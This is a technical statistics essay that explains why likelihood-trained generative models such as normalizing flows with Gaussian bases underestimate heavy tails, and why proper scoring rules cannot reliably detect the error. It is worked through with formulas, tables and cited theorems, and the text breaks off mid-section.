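# Why maximum-likelihood generative models misrepresent tails, and how to test for it

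## Density models, likelihood and heavy tails

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples and can then draw new examples from it. Some models generate text or pictures, and others simulate rainfall, insurance claims or market prices, where the rare, very large values matter most. These models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to give the observed data as high a probability as possible. The trained model can match the bulk of a distribution (the region where most of its probability lies) and still get the frequency and size of extreme events wrong.

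The Gaussian, or normal, distribution and the Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom look much alike in the middle but have very different tails. Both are symmetric humps centred on zero. If each has a scale of one (for the Gaussian, the scale is the standard deviation), half of the Gaussian's values lie within 0.67 of zero, and half of the Student-t's lie within 0.82. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020), the chance of a value above 10 is 1 in 1.31 × 10^23 for the Gaussian and 1 in 203 for the Student-t.

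Taleb was discussing the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which went bust in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a ten-sigma (ten standard deviation) event. Suppose someone had been 99.9% sure beforehand that the losses were Gaussian, with this Student-t as the only alternative. One loss past ten scales would reduce that confidence to about 2 × 10^−18. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2011) takes a similar approach to the 25-sigma losses of Goldman, Citi and other banks. A widely repeated estimate put such a loss at once in 100,000 years, but under a Gaussian with one draw per trading day, it would occur about once in 1.3 × 10^135 years.

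Heavy tails occur in laboratory measurements as well as in finance, the usual example. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared repeated measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. The differences, in units of their stated uncertainty, followed Student-t distributions, many with close to one degree of freedom. Five-sigma disagreements occurred up to 100,000 times more often than they would if the errors were normal with the stated uncertainties.

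### Density models and maximum likelihood

A density model assigns a density q(x) to every possible observation x. The probability that an observation lands in a region is the integral of q over that region, so q must be nonnegative everywhere and integrate to one. A neural network can output a number for each x, and exponentiating that number makes it positive. Making q integrate to one is harder because it requires an integral over every possible x, which is usually intractable in high dimensions.

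*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the main families of generative model as ways to avoid this integral. Autoregressive models, which include most language models, give each component of an observation a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Each conditional distribution sums to one by construction, so their product does too. Normalizing flows use a change of variables instead.

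Write p for the true distribution of the data. Nobody has access to p itself, only to N observations x₁, …, x_N drawn from it. The log-likelihood of a model is its average log density on those observations:

(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the average log-likelihood is measured in nats, and papers often report its negative as a loss. A log-likelihood can be positive because densities can exceed one. Its value means little unless compared with another model's on the same data. As N grows, the average approaches the expected value E_p[log q(x)], where x is drawn from the data distribution p.

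The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from data to model is the expected log-likelihood lost by using q where p is the truth:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x)] − E_p[log q(x)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree (up to regions of probability zero). Its first term does not depend on the model, so the parameters that maximize the second expectation also minimize the divergence. Maximizing the average log-likelihood is therefore the same problem as minimizing the KL divergence. In practice, a sample average replaces the expectation, so training never requires evaluating p.

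Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5, but a model assigns heads a probability of 0.6. The expected log-likelihood per toss is ln 0.5 = −0.693 nats under the true distribution and 0.5 ln 0.6 + 0.5 ln 0.4 = −0.714 nats under the model. The KL divergence is the difference, about 0.020 nats per toss.

KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, so the order of the two distributions matters. Lai and colleagues point out that KL(p‖q) is infinite if the model gives zero density to any region where data can fall. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes a model to put some density everywhere data can fall. This does not establish how strong the push is far out in the tail, where observations are few.

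### Normalizing flows and the change of variables

A normalizing flow draws z from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and computes x = T(z), where T is an invertible map with adjustable parameters. Both T and its inverse must be differentiable. In *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain that the name comes from the inverse map, which "normalizes" data by taking them back to the base distribution.

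Start with one dimension and an increasing T. Let b be the base density. A short interval of width dz around z holds probability b(z)dz. The map carries this interval to one around x whose width is T′(z)dz, where T′ is the slope, and the probability inside stays the same. Density is probability per unit of width, so

q(x) = b(z) / T′(z), with z = T⁻¹(x).

If T(z) = exp(z) and the base distribution is a standard Gaussian, the point z = 2 maps to x = 7.39. The slope of T at z = 2 is also 7.39, so the map stretches the neighbourhood of that point by a factor of 7.39 and divides the density by the same factor. The base density at z = 2 is 0.054, so the model density at x = 7.39 is 0.054/7.39, or about 0.0073.

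Rearranging the formula gives the slope needed to produce a target density: T′(z) = b(z)/q(T(z)). In one dimension, an increasing map with this slope always exists. It sends each quantile of the base to the same quantile of the target, so the base's 90th percentile goes to the target's 90th percentile. For the Gaussian base and Student-t target from the opening, the map sends 1 to 1.32, 3 to 19.2 and 5 to about 1,320. Its slope grows without limit. In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020) proved that no Lipschitz map (one that never stretches the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor) can turn a Gaussian's tail into one like the Student-t's.

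In many dimensions, volume takes the place of width. The matrix of all partial derivatives of a map is its Jacobian, J, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map expands a tiny volume around a point. The formula becomes

q(x) = b(T⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|, where J is the Jacobian of T⁻¹,

and in logarithms, log q(x) = log b(z) + log |det J(x)|. This is an exact log density, and software can maximize its average over the data directly. When a flow chains several maps one after another, their log-determinants add up.

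General determinants take a lot of computation, so designers choose maps whose Jacobian determinants are easy to compute. In a common design the j-th output is xⱼ = μⱼ + exp(σⱼ)·zⱼ, where neural networks compute μⱼ and σⱼ from only z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁. The Jacobian of such a map is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries exp(σⱼ), and the log density is log b(z) minus the sum of the σⱼ. Papamakarios and colleagues show that some differentiable, invertible map exists between any two well-behaved densities, but a particular architecture may not be able to represent one.

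### Heavy tails, light tails and the tail index

"Heavy-tailed" has several meanings in the literature, and Taleb writes "fat tails" instead because he finds the phrase ambiguous. *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows* (Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer, 2022) and much of the other work on flows define it using the moment-generating function E[exp(λX)]. A variable X is heavy-tailed to the right if this expectation is infinite for every λ above 0, and light-tailed to the right otherwise. The left tail of X is heavy if −X is heavy-tailed to the right.

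A distribution has a light right tail if E[exp(λX)] is finite for some λ > 0, which means the tail decays at least exponentially fast. For an exponential variable with mean one, this expectation is 1/(1 − λ) when λ < 1 and infinite when λ ≥ 1, so the exponential is light-tailed. For a standard Gaussian it is exp(λ²/2), which is finite for every λ. The density of a Student-t falls only as a power of x, and exp(λx) grows faster than any power, so the expectation is infinite for every λ > 0 and the distribution is heavy-tailed.

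The most important heavy tails for this subject are power laws, P(X > x) = L(x)·x^(−α), where L is a function that changes so slowly that it hardly matters far out. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. In Taleb's wealth example, 1 person in 62.5 has more than 1 million, 1 in 250 has more than 2 million and 1 in 1,000 has more than 4 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the proportion of people above that level by four, and since 2² = 4, the tail index is 2. Under a Gaussian, each further doubling cuts the probability by a much larger factor than the last.

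The tail index also determines which moments are finite. For a positive variable, the expected value of X^β is the integral of β·x^(β−1)·P(X > x). For a power-law tail, the integrand behaves like x^(β−1−α) at large x, so the integral is finite when β is below α and infinite when β is above it. At β = α, the answer depends on L. The variance (β = 2) is therefore infinite for α below 2, and the mean (β = 1) is infinite for α below 1.

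The Student-t distribution is a convenient example of all this because its tail index equals its degrees of freedom, ν. Every row below has scale one.

| Distribution | Middle half lies within | Chance of a value above 10 | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, α = 1 | ±1.00 | 1 in 32 | no finite mean |
| Student-t, α = 2 | ±0.82 | 1 in 203 | finite mean, infinite variance |
| Student-t, α = 3 | ±0.76 | 1 in 940 | finite variance |
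| Student-t, α = 4 | ±0.74 | 1 in 3,560 | finite variance, infinite fourth moment |
| Gaussian | ±0.67 | 1 in 1.31 × 10^23 | all finite |

Any finite sample has a finite average and variance, so an infinite moment can't be observed directly in data. Instead, the sample moment depends heavily on a few points. Taleb raised each price change in 46 years of silver prices to the fourth power and added them up, and a single day contributed 94% of the total. For Gaussian data over a similar span, the largest observation should contribute about 0.8%.

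Some heavy-tailed variables have no finite tail index. One is the lognormal variable exp(z) from the flow example, where z is Gaussian. Its moment-generating function is infinite for every positive λ, but all its moments are finite.

Many papers report the shape ξ = 1/α instead of α, so a larger number means a heavier tail. Jaini and colleagues use the letter α for a different exponent, which equals 1 + ξ for a power law. Estimating ξ or its reciprocal from a sample is difficult enough to need a separate discussion.

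### Beyond a threshold

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, has a general result about tails. Choose a high threshold u, keep only the exceedances (the observations larger than u), and look at the excess y = X − u. As u rises, the distribution of the excess approaches a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale that may depend on u, and for ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ). This is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. If the excess, suitably rescaled, converges to any non-degenerate distribution, the limit has this form (Hickling and Prangle, 2024, *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*). Some distributions fail this convergence condition, but the common textbook ones meet it.

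A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with index 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means the variable has a finite upper limit. The exponential, the Gaussian and the heavy-tailed lognormal all have ξ = 0, so ξ = 0 does not by itself imply a light tail. The Pareto distribution, P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α) for x above u, satisfies the formula exactly, with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α.

The theorem describes how far exceedances go past the threshold u, but not how often they occur, which is given by P(X > u). The two distributions from the opening differ in both the size and the frequency of their exceedances. The mean of values above 10 is 10.1 for the Gaussian and 20.1 for the Student-t.

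Two standard quantities put numbers on this. The quantile Q(p) is the smallest value y for which P(X ≤ y) is at least p, so 99% of observations fall at or below Q(0.99). Finance calls it value at risk. Expected shortfall is the mean of the values beyond the quantile:

ES(p) = E[X | X > Q(p)]

For a Pareto variable that starts at u, Q(p) = u·(1 − p)^(−1/α). Averaging the quantiles above level p then gives

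ES(p) = Q(p) · α/(α − 1), for α above 1.

Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, derive this multiplier, and the closed form in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) agrees with it. With u = 1 and α = 2, the 99% quantile is 10 and the expected shortfall is 20. With α = 1.5, they are 21.5 and 64.6. The multiplier rises from 2 at α = 2 to 3 at α = 1.5 and 11 at α = 1.1, so when the tail is very heavy, a small error in the tail index causes a large error in expected shortfall. At α = 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite. For a standard Gaussian, the 99% quantile is 2.33 and the expected shortfall is 2.67, a ratio of 1.15 that shrinks toward 1 at higher quantiles.

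Real data rarely follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range. Charpentier and Flachaire note that the form may hold only in the very high tail, say above the 99.9% quantile. If a share s of the observations exceeds u and the tail above u is Pareto, then for levels p above 1 − s the quantile is Q(p) = u·((1 − p)/s)^(−1/α), and the expected shortfall is still α/(α − 1) times the quantile. For example, if 5% of values exceed 3 and α = 2, the 99.9% quantile is 3·√50, or 21.2, and the expected shortfall is 42.4. This calculation assumes that α is known. With a finite sample, both α and the expected shortfall must be estimated from the few observations above u.

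## How little likelihood charges for a wrong tail

A model can underestimate expected shortfall by almost half and still have almost the best possible log-likelihood. The expected log-likelihood is an average over the data, so a region with 1% of the observations has a weight of 1%, however large its values are.

### The cost beyond a threshold

Choose a high threshold u and let s = P(X > u) be the true probability of an exceedance. Suppose the model's density q equals the true density p everywhere below u, and the model also has the right value of s. Only the shape of the tail is wrong. Below u the ratio p/q is one and its logarithm is zero, so

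KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] dx, taken over x > u.

Above u, write p(x) = s·p_u(x) and q(x) = s·q_u(x), where p_u and q_u are the densities of the exceedances alone. Each of them integrates to one. The factor s cancels inside the logarithm but remains outside it:

KL(p‖q) = s · KL(p_u‖q_u).

A wrong tail shape lowers the average log-likelihood by the average loss per exceedance times s, the probability of an exceedance. If the model also has the wrong exceedance probability, s′ instead of s, the loss grows by s log(s/s′) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − s′)), the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with those probabilities. This term is small too. It is 0.0019 nats per observation when the model assigns exceedances a probability of 0.5% and the true probability is 1%.

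For a worked example, let u be the true 99% quantile and let the truth above it be Pareto with tail index α = 3. The mean excess over u is u/(α − 1), which is u/2. Give the model an exponential tail above u with the same mean excess. (Maximum likelihood would choose this exponential out of all exponentials, because it matches the mean.) Under the truth, log(x/u) has mean 1/α, so the average log densities of an exceedance are

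- true tail: log(α/u) − (α + 1)/α
- exponential tail: log((α − 1)/u) − 1

The difference is −log(1 − 1/α) − 1/α. For α = 3, this is 0.405 − 0.333 = 0.072 nats per exceedance. Only 1 observation in 100 is an exceedance, so the difference is about 0.0007 nats per observation. A model that gave a fair coin a 0.519 probability of heads would have the same expected loss per toss, relative to the true model.

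The errors in the tail are much larger. One exceedance in 100 lies beyond the 99.99% quantile, so the true quantile is u·100^(1/3) = 4.64u, while the exponential's is u + (u/2)·ln 100 = 3.30u. The true expected shortfall at that level is 6.96u, and the exponential's is 3.80u. The table repeats the calculation for other tail indices, each time using the exponential with the correct mean excess. The last column gives the test set size at which the likelihood gap should reach two standard errors.

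| True α | Cost per exceedance (nats) | 99.99% quantile, true and model | Expected shortfall there, true and model | Test points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 10.0u, 5.61u | 20.0u, 6.61u | no finite standard error |
| 3 | 0.072 | 4.64u, 3.30u | 6.96u, 3.80u | 60,000 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 3.16u, 2.54u | 4.22u, 2.87u | 65,000 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 2.51u, 2.15u | 3.14u, 2.40u | 80,000 |

### How many test points the gap needs

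An expected gap of 0.0007 nats is no use to a modeller who can't distinguish it from noise. Let d = log p(x) − log q(x) for one held-out observation. For 99% of observations d is zero. For an exceedance with α = 3, writing r = x/u,

d = log 1.5 − 4 log r + 2(r − 1).

Among exceedances, d has mean 0.072, as before. Its variance is the variance of 2r, which is 3, plus the variance of 4 log r, which is 16/9, minus 4 for the covariance, for a total of 7/9. Over all observations, d has mean 0.00072 and variance of about 0.01 × (7/9 + 0.072²) = 0.0078, so its standard deviation is 0.088, more than 120 times the mean. The average of d over n held-out points has standard error 0.088/√n, so the mean is twice the standard error when n is about 60,000, which includes about 600 exceedances.

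This count is optimistic. At 60,000 points the expected gap equals two standard errors, so the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. The calculation also compares the model with the true density, which is unknown in practice. We can only compare models that are both wrong somewhere, and a difference in how well they fit the bulk can easily exceed 0.0007 nats in either direction.

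The evidence also comes from very few points. The exponential has a higher density than the truth between 1.26u and 2.98u, so the 46% of exceedances that fall there favour the wrong model. Values past 2.98u count against it, but they make up only about 1 in 2,650 observations. The largest of 600 exceedances is typically around 8.4u, contributing 6.7 nats to an expected total of 43. At α = 2, d has infinite variance, so the sum depends heavily on its largest terms and the usual standard error is not valid.

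If the model's tail becomes wrong only further out, the loss in log-likelihood shrinks in proportion to the share of data beyond that point. An exponential tail that starts at the 99.99% quantile lowers the log-likelihood by 0.000007 nats per observation, and a test would need about 6 million points to contain the same 600 exceedances.

### Tails that are too heavy

A model can also exaggerate the tail at little cost. Take any true density p and let the model be

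q(x) = 0.99·p(x) + 0.01·c(x),

where c is the Cauchy density (the Student-t with one degree of freedom). Since c is never negative, q(x) is at least 0.99·p(x) at every point. The log ratio log(p/q) therefore never exceeds −log 0.99 = 0.01005, and neither does its average. So the model loses at most 0.01005 nats per observation, yet its mean is undefined, because the Cauchy has no mean and 1% of the model's draws come from it. If p is the standard Gaussian, the chance of a value above 10 rises from 1 in 1.31 × 10^23 to about 1 in 3,150.

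The same bound, −log(1 − ε), holds for any Cauchy share ε. If the share is one in a million, the loss is at most about a millionth of a nat, but the mean is still undefined. A million samples would contain about one draw from the Cauchy, which someone looking at them could easily miss.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about means. The paper studies the KL penalties that keep a language model close to its original version during training on human feedback, but the theorem covers any distributions on the real line. If Q is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any tolerance ε there is a distribution P with mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε. The construction raises the probability of values beyond a far point t to about c/t. This adds at least c to the mean, while KL(P‖Q) shrinks to zero as t grows.

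Suppose the model Q is a Pareto distribution with α = 2, starting at 1. Its mean is 2, and it gives values above a million a probability of 10^−12. Suppose that under the true distribution P such values occur once in 100,000 draws, with the same Pareto shape beyond a million. The true mean is then about 22, but the model's log-likelihood is on average only 0.00015 nats per observation lower than the truth's.

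Kwa and colleagues also proved that this can't happen when Q is light-tailed, because a small KL divergence then forces the two means to be close. A good likelihood is therefore some evidence that a light-tailed model's mean is accurate. It is much weaker evidence about expected shortfall at a high level, which is an average over a tiny fraction of the data. In the Pareto and exponential example, the two means are equal, but the model's expected shortfall at the 99.99% level is 45% too low.

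### Likelihood and samples in high dimensions

With many dimensions, a mixture can be mostly rubbish and keep a good likelihood. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, present an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let p now stand for a very good image model and q for a bad one, such as white noise. Draw from p 1% of the time and from q 99% of the time. Then

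log [0.01·p(x) + 0.99·q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100,

so the mixture loses at most 4.61 nats per image, although 99 of every 100 samples are noise. In one dimension 4.61 nats would be an enormous loss. For the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, and 4.61 nats comes to 0.0045 per pixel.

Conversely, a model that stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them produces convincing samples but has a very poor likelihood on new images. If this lookup table replaces the white noise in the mixture, the mixture produces convincing samples 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is within 4.61 nats of the good model's. Theis and colleagues concluded that likelihood and how good samples look are largely independent.

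They advised evaluating a model on the task it is meant for, and did not conclude that likelihood is useless. If someone uses the noise mixture to classify a real image or fill in its missing pixels, the good model's density at that image exceeds the noise density by far more than a factor of 99, so the posterior weight falls almost entirely on the good model and the predictions hardly change. But if the task is to simulate floods or losses, the samples themselves are what matter, and 99% of the mixture's samples come from the bad component. One variable's tail error matters even less in a joint likelihood over many variables, because 0.0007 nats is tiny beside differences of whole nats elsewhere.

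### No proper scoring rule separates tails

Replacing log-likelihood with another score does not remove the difficulty. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast distribution once the outcome is known, and it is proper if the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. The negative log density is proper, and so is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and a step from zero to one at the outcome.

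Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that every proper scoring rule has the same blind spot. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when the data come from G, with lower scores better. Let F have a heavier tail than G, and let M = λF + (1 − λ)G be a mixture with a small share λ of F. The proof is short:

1. The expected score is linear in the data distribution, so S(M, M) = λ·S(M, F) + (1 − λ)·S(M, G).
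2. Because the score is proper, S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M) and S(M, F) ≥ S(F, F).
3. Putting these together and rearranging gives S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The second bracket does not depend on λ, so when it is finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as λ does, and the mixture's score continuously approaches the best possible score.

A tiny change to a distribution can make its tail index jump. Let the true distribution G be Pareto with α = 3, let F be Pareto with α = 1, both starting at 1, and consider the mixture (1 − λ)G + λF with λ equal to one in a million. The probability that the mixture exceeds x is approximately 10^−6/x + 1/x³. The two terms are equal at x = 1,000, where each is 10^−9, and the heavier tail dominates beyond that point. The mixture therefore has tail index 1 for every λ above zero, yet at this λ its expected log score is within 0.0000009 nats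 of G's. For any true distribution, if a distribution with a heavier tail index exists, mixing in a small enough weight of it gives a forecast that has the heavier tail index and an expected log score within any chosen tolerance of the best.

When F is a Cauchy and G a Gaussian, the second bracket is infinite under the log score, so the inequality gives no useful bound. The bound −log(1 − λ) from the Cauchy mixture covers that case. The theorem constructs forecasts whose tails are too heavy, but the threshold formula gives a similar result for log-likelihood with tails that are too light, provided the truth has a finite mean. As the threshold u where the exponential tail is attached increases, the loss in expected log-likelihood goes to zero, while the model's tail remains exponential.

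A strictly proper score, such as log-likelihood, still ranks the truth first, and with enough data it will separate the truth from any one wrong forecast. But the theorem rules out a fixed score gap below which one could be sure the tail index was right. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that the tail index is often only a step toward a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and that scores can evaluate those quantities better.

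Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, had already proved the result for the CRPS and its weighted versions. They also derived a formula for the expected CRPS when truth and forecast are both generalized Pareto, which shows how large tail errors can be at an ordinary score. If the truth has scale 1 and shape ξ = 0.1, its own expected score is 0.58. A forecast with half the scale and half the shape scores 0.68, as does a forecast with both parameters multiplied by about 1.63. The true 99.99% quantile is 15.1, but the first forecast puts it at 5.8 and the second at about 35.

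*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using many scores at once fails as well, even though a forecast that does well on one could do badly on another. Suppose some collection of proper scores did penalize every forecast with a heavier tail than the truth G, by at least a fixed margin on at least one score. If we mix a share λ of any heavier-tailed H into G, then by the inequality in step 3, some score in the collection must have a gap between G and H, with H as the truth, of at least the margin times (1 − λ)/λ. This lower bound grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so no finite number bounds the gaps across the collection.

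For the CRPS and related scores, the gap between two distributions is the same whichever one is the truth. A collection of such scores would therefore give an infinite penalty to every forecast whose tail is too heavy, so it could not rank a slightly wrong forecast above a very wrong one. Allen and colleagues call this "all or nothing" and instead propose tail calibration, which directly compares forecast and observed exceedances.

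### Where likelihood does register the tail

Log-likelihood can still separate tails when the candidates come from a small parametric family. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, keep only the largest k observations, divide each by the threshold just below them, and score the results against the Pareto distribution that each model's tail index implies. Adding a trace of Cauchy to a model replaces that Pareto distribution with a different one, so the mixture trick no longer works. The method requires knowing each model's tail index, which is easy for a textbook distribution and harder for a neural network.

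They simulated samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points from two heavy-tailed families, the Fréchet and the Burr, both with ξ = 1, and scored the candidate values 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. At 1,000 points the true value had no clear advantage. At 100,000 it nearly always scored best for the Fréchet data, but for the Burr data it did so consistently only when k was a small fraction of the sample. This fits the threshold calculation, in which separating ξ = 1 from ξ = 1.2 by two standard errors takes about 460 exact Pareto exceedances. The smallest samples supplied at most 250. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on neural networks that predict from tables of data, also cautions that rare events can need large samples even where a suitable score exists.

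Likelihood also penalizes a wrong tail heavily when the mismatch is extreme. The negative log density of a Gaussian grows like x²/(2σ²), so its average over data with infinite variance is infinite, and so is the KL divergence. The same holds for every sub-Gaussian model, meaning one whose tails fall at least as fast as some Gaussian's. For a model with an exponential tail, the KL divergence becomes infinite only when the mean of the data does, at α ≤ 1.

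The average loss over a finite sample is finite, but one point can dominate it, as with Taleb's silver prices. The largest absolute value among N draws from the Student-t with α = 2 is typically near √N. Under a standard Gaussian model, that point adds about half a nat to the average loss, however large N is. The effect also appears in training. *Lipschitz-regularized gradient flows and generative particle algorithms for high-dimensional scarce data* (2022) describes experiments that moved samples from heavy-tailed starting distributions toward a Gaussian by reducing a KL-type divergence. The method worked reasonably well except on the two starting distributions with infinite second moments.

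In *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) object that minimizing KL divergence, as maximum likelihood does, puts too much weight on the tails, because the loss is unbounded when a model gives nearly zero probability to something that then happens. A few outliers can then spoil the fit to most of the data. They recommend other divergences for decisions with bounded losses.

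Suppose we fit a single Gaussian to Student-t data with α = 3 and scale one. With a standard deviation of 1, the Gaussian loses 0.65 nats per observation relative to the true distribution. Maximum likelihood raises the standard deviation to 1.73, to match the data's variance, and the loss falls to 0.19. The fit is now too wide in the middle, with half of its values within 1.17 of zero, compared with 0.76 for the data. Its tail is still far too light. It gives a value above 10 a probability of about 1 in 260 million, when the true probability is 1 in 940. Theis and colleagues saw the same stretching when they fitted one Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The maximum-likelihood fit spread out over the gaps between clusters, while the fits from two other training objectives covered only one cluster.

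The disagreement is mostly about how flexible the model is. A single Gaussian has one scale for bulk and tail, so it can only reduce the large loss on outliers by fitting the bulk worse. A flexible model can fit the bulk closely and adjust the region above the 99% quantile separately. Suppose its tail there is Gaussian, the truth is the same Pareto with α = 3, and maximum likelihood picks the best half-Gaussian for the excesses. The expected log-likelihood is then 0.49 nats per exceedance below that of the true tail, seven times the exponential's shortfall, but only 0.005 nats per observation. The Gaussian's 99.99% quantile is 3.58u, slightly better than the exponential's because the fitted scale is inflated. Further out the Gaussian is less accurate than the exponential, and it puts the 99.9999% quantile at 4.9u when the truth is 21.5u.

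Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* that giving extremes more weight in the training score improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened forecasts of ordinary winds.

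## Why a Gaussian base distribution gives light tails

Many normalizing flows would get a heavy tail wrong even if likelihood strongly penalized the error. They start from a Gaussian and stretch it by a bounded factor, which can't make its tail heavy.

### Lipschitz maps keep light tails light

The one-dimensional theorem of Jaini and colleagues concerns a variable Z that is light-tailed to the right and an increasing map T whose slope never exceeds L. Under these conditions, X = T(Z) is also light-tailed to the right. The proof is short:

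1. Because Z is light-tailed, E[exp(cZ)] is finite for some c > 0.
2. For z ≥ 0, the bound on the slope gives T(z) ≤ T(0) + Lz. For z < 0, T(z) ≤ T(0) because T is increasing.
3. So for any λ > 0, E[exp(λT(Z))] ≤ exp(λT(0)) · (1 + E[exp(λLZ)]).
4. With λ = c/L the right-hand side is finite, so X is light-tailed.

Only the map's slope far from the origin affects whether the output is light-tailed. If the slope stays below some bound from a point z₀ onward, the output is light-tailed, however steep the map is in the middle.

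In more than one dimension, Jaini and colleagues call a random vector heavy-tailed if its length has a heavy-tailed distribution. The same proof works with lengths in place of values, since a Lipschitz map satisfies ‖T(z)‖ ≤ ‖T(0)‖ + L‖z‖. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) extends the argument to other models that transform Gaussian noise, and to base distributions whose log density is concave, such as the exponential. Its example is a generative adversarial network that failed to reproduce a bivariate Cauchy distribution.

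T sends each quantile of the base to the same quantile of the output, so step 2 bounds every upper quantile of X by T(0) plus L times the corresponding Gaussian quantile. X therefore can't have even an exponential tail. *Fat–Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2022) proves more generally that if the base tail falls like exp(−ax^p), a Lipschitz map can change a but can't reduce p, which is 2 for a Gaussian.

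This rules out some targets that are light-tailed by definition. Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026), in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, discuss a standard model of share prices, the Merton jump-diffusion, which adds random Gaussian jumps to Gaussian noise. Its moment-generating function is finite everywhere, yet it grows faster than that of any Gaussian, so no Lipschitz map of a Gaussian matches it exactly. They also give a bound for portfolios. If an L-Lipschitz generator turns Gaussian noise into asset returns, then any portfolio return R whose vector of weights has length at most one satisfies

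P(|R − m| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)), where m is the median of R.

### The slope a heavy tail needs

Take a Pareto target with α = 3 and minimum 1, so that P(X > x) = x^(−3). Matching its quantiles to those of a standard Gaussian requires T(z)^(−3) = P(Z > z), so

T(z) = P(Z > z)^(−1/3).

The slope of T is T′(z) = T(z)·h(z)/3, where h(z) is the Gaussian density at z divided by P(Z > z). For large z, h(z) is slightly above z. The last column of the table is for a second map, which equals T up to z = 4 and then continues in a straight line.

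| z | Chance of a larger base value | T(z) | Slope of T | Straight beyond z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1.26 | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 3.53 | 2.8 | 3.53 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 9.05 | 9.9 | 9.05 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 152 | 262 | 76.1 |
| 6 | 1 in 1.01 billion | 1,005 | 2,060 | 121 |

T grows roughly like exp(z²/(2α)) for a target with tail index α, which is exp(z²/6) when α = 3. Jaini and colleagues show that for a Gaussian base and a power-law target, the slope of T at the u-quantile grows like (1 − u)^(−1/α), apart from a slowly changing factor. With α = 3, the slope is about ten times steeper at a quantile that is exceeded a thousand times less often.

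A map from a Gaussian to a heavy-tailed distribution must have an unbounded slope, but an unbounded slope doesn't guarantee a heavy tail. For example, the map z ↦ −log P(Z > z) turns a Gaussian Z into an exponential variable, which is light-tailed, even though the map's slope h(z) grows without limit.

*Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer result that does not assume a bounded slope. It starts from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, Var(T(Z)) ≤ E[T′(Z)²], where T is the map and Z is a standard Gaussian. The root-mean-square slope of T must therefore be at least the standard deviation of the target. For a Student-t with 2.1 degrees of freedom, which has variance 21, this minimum is about 4.6. If a model only approximates the target, to within a Wasserstein distance ε (the root-mean-square distance between the two under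 the best pairing of their values), the minimum falls by at most ε. Similar inequalities link higher moments of the target to higher moments of the slope.

However, the average can be small even when the map is steep in places. For the Pareto target the same bound is only 0.87, because almost no Gaussian draws land where the map is steep. Steep maps also magnify numerical errors, as Tam and colleagues point out. In the table, a rounding error of 10^−6 in z becomes 0.00026 in x at z = 5. Tam and colleagues trained a flow with a Gaussian base on a Student-t target with 2.1 degrees of freedom, and it severely underestimated the tails.

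### Imitating a heavy tail over the range of the data

The straight-line map in the table is Lipschitz with constant 44.5, so its output has a light tail. But it matches the Pareto target exactly up to the 1-in-31,600 level. A sample of 10,000 points typically reaches only about z = 3.7, so most samples of that size contain no points from the region where the two maps differ.

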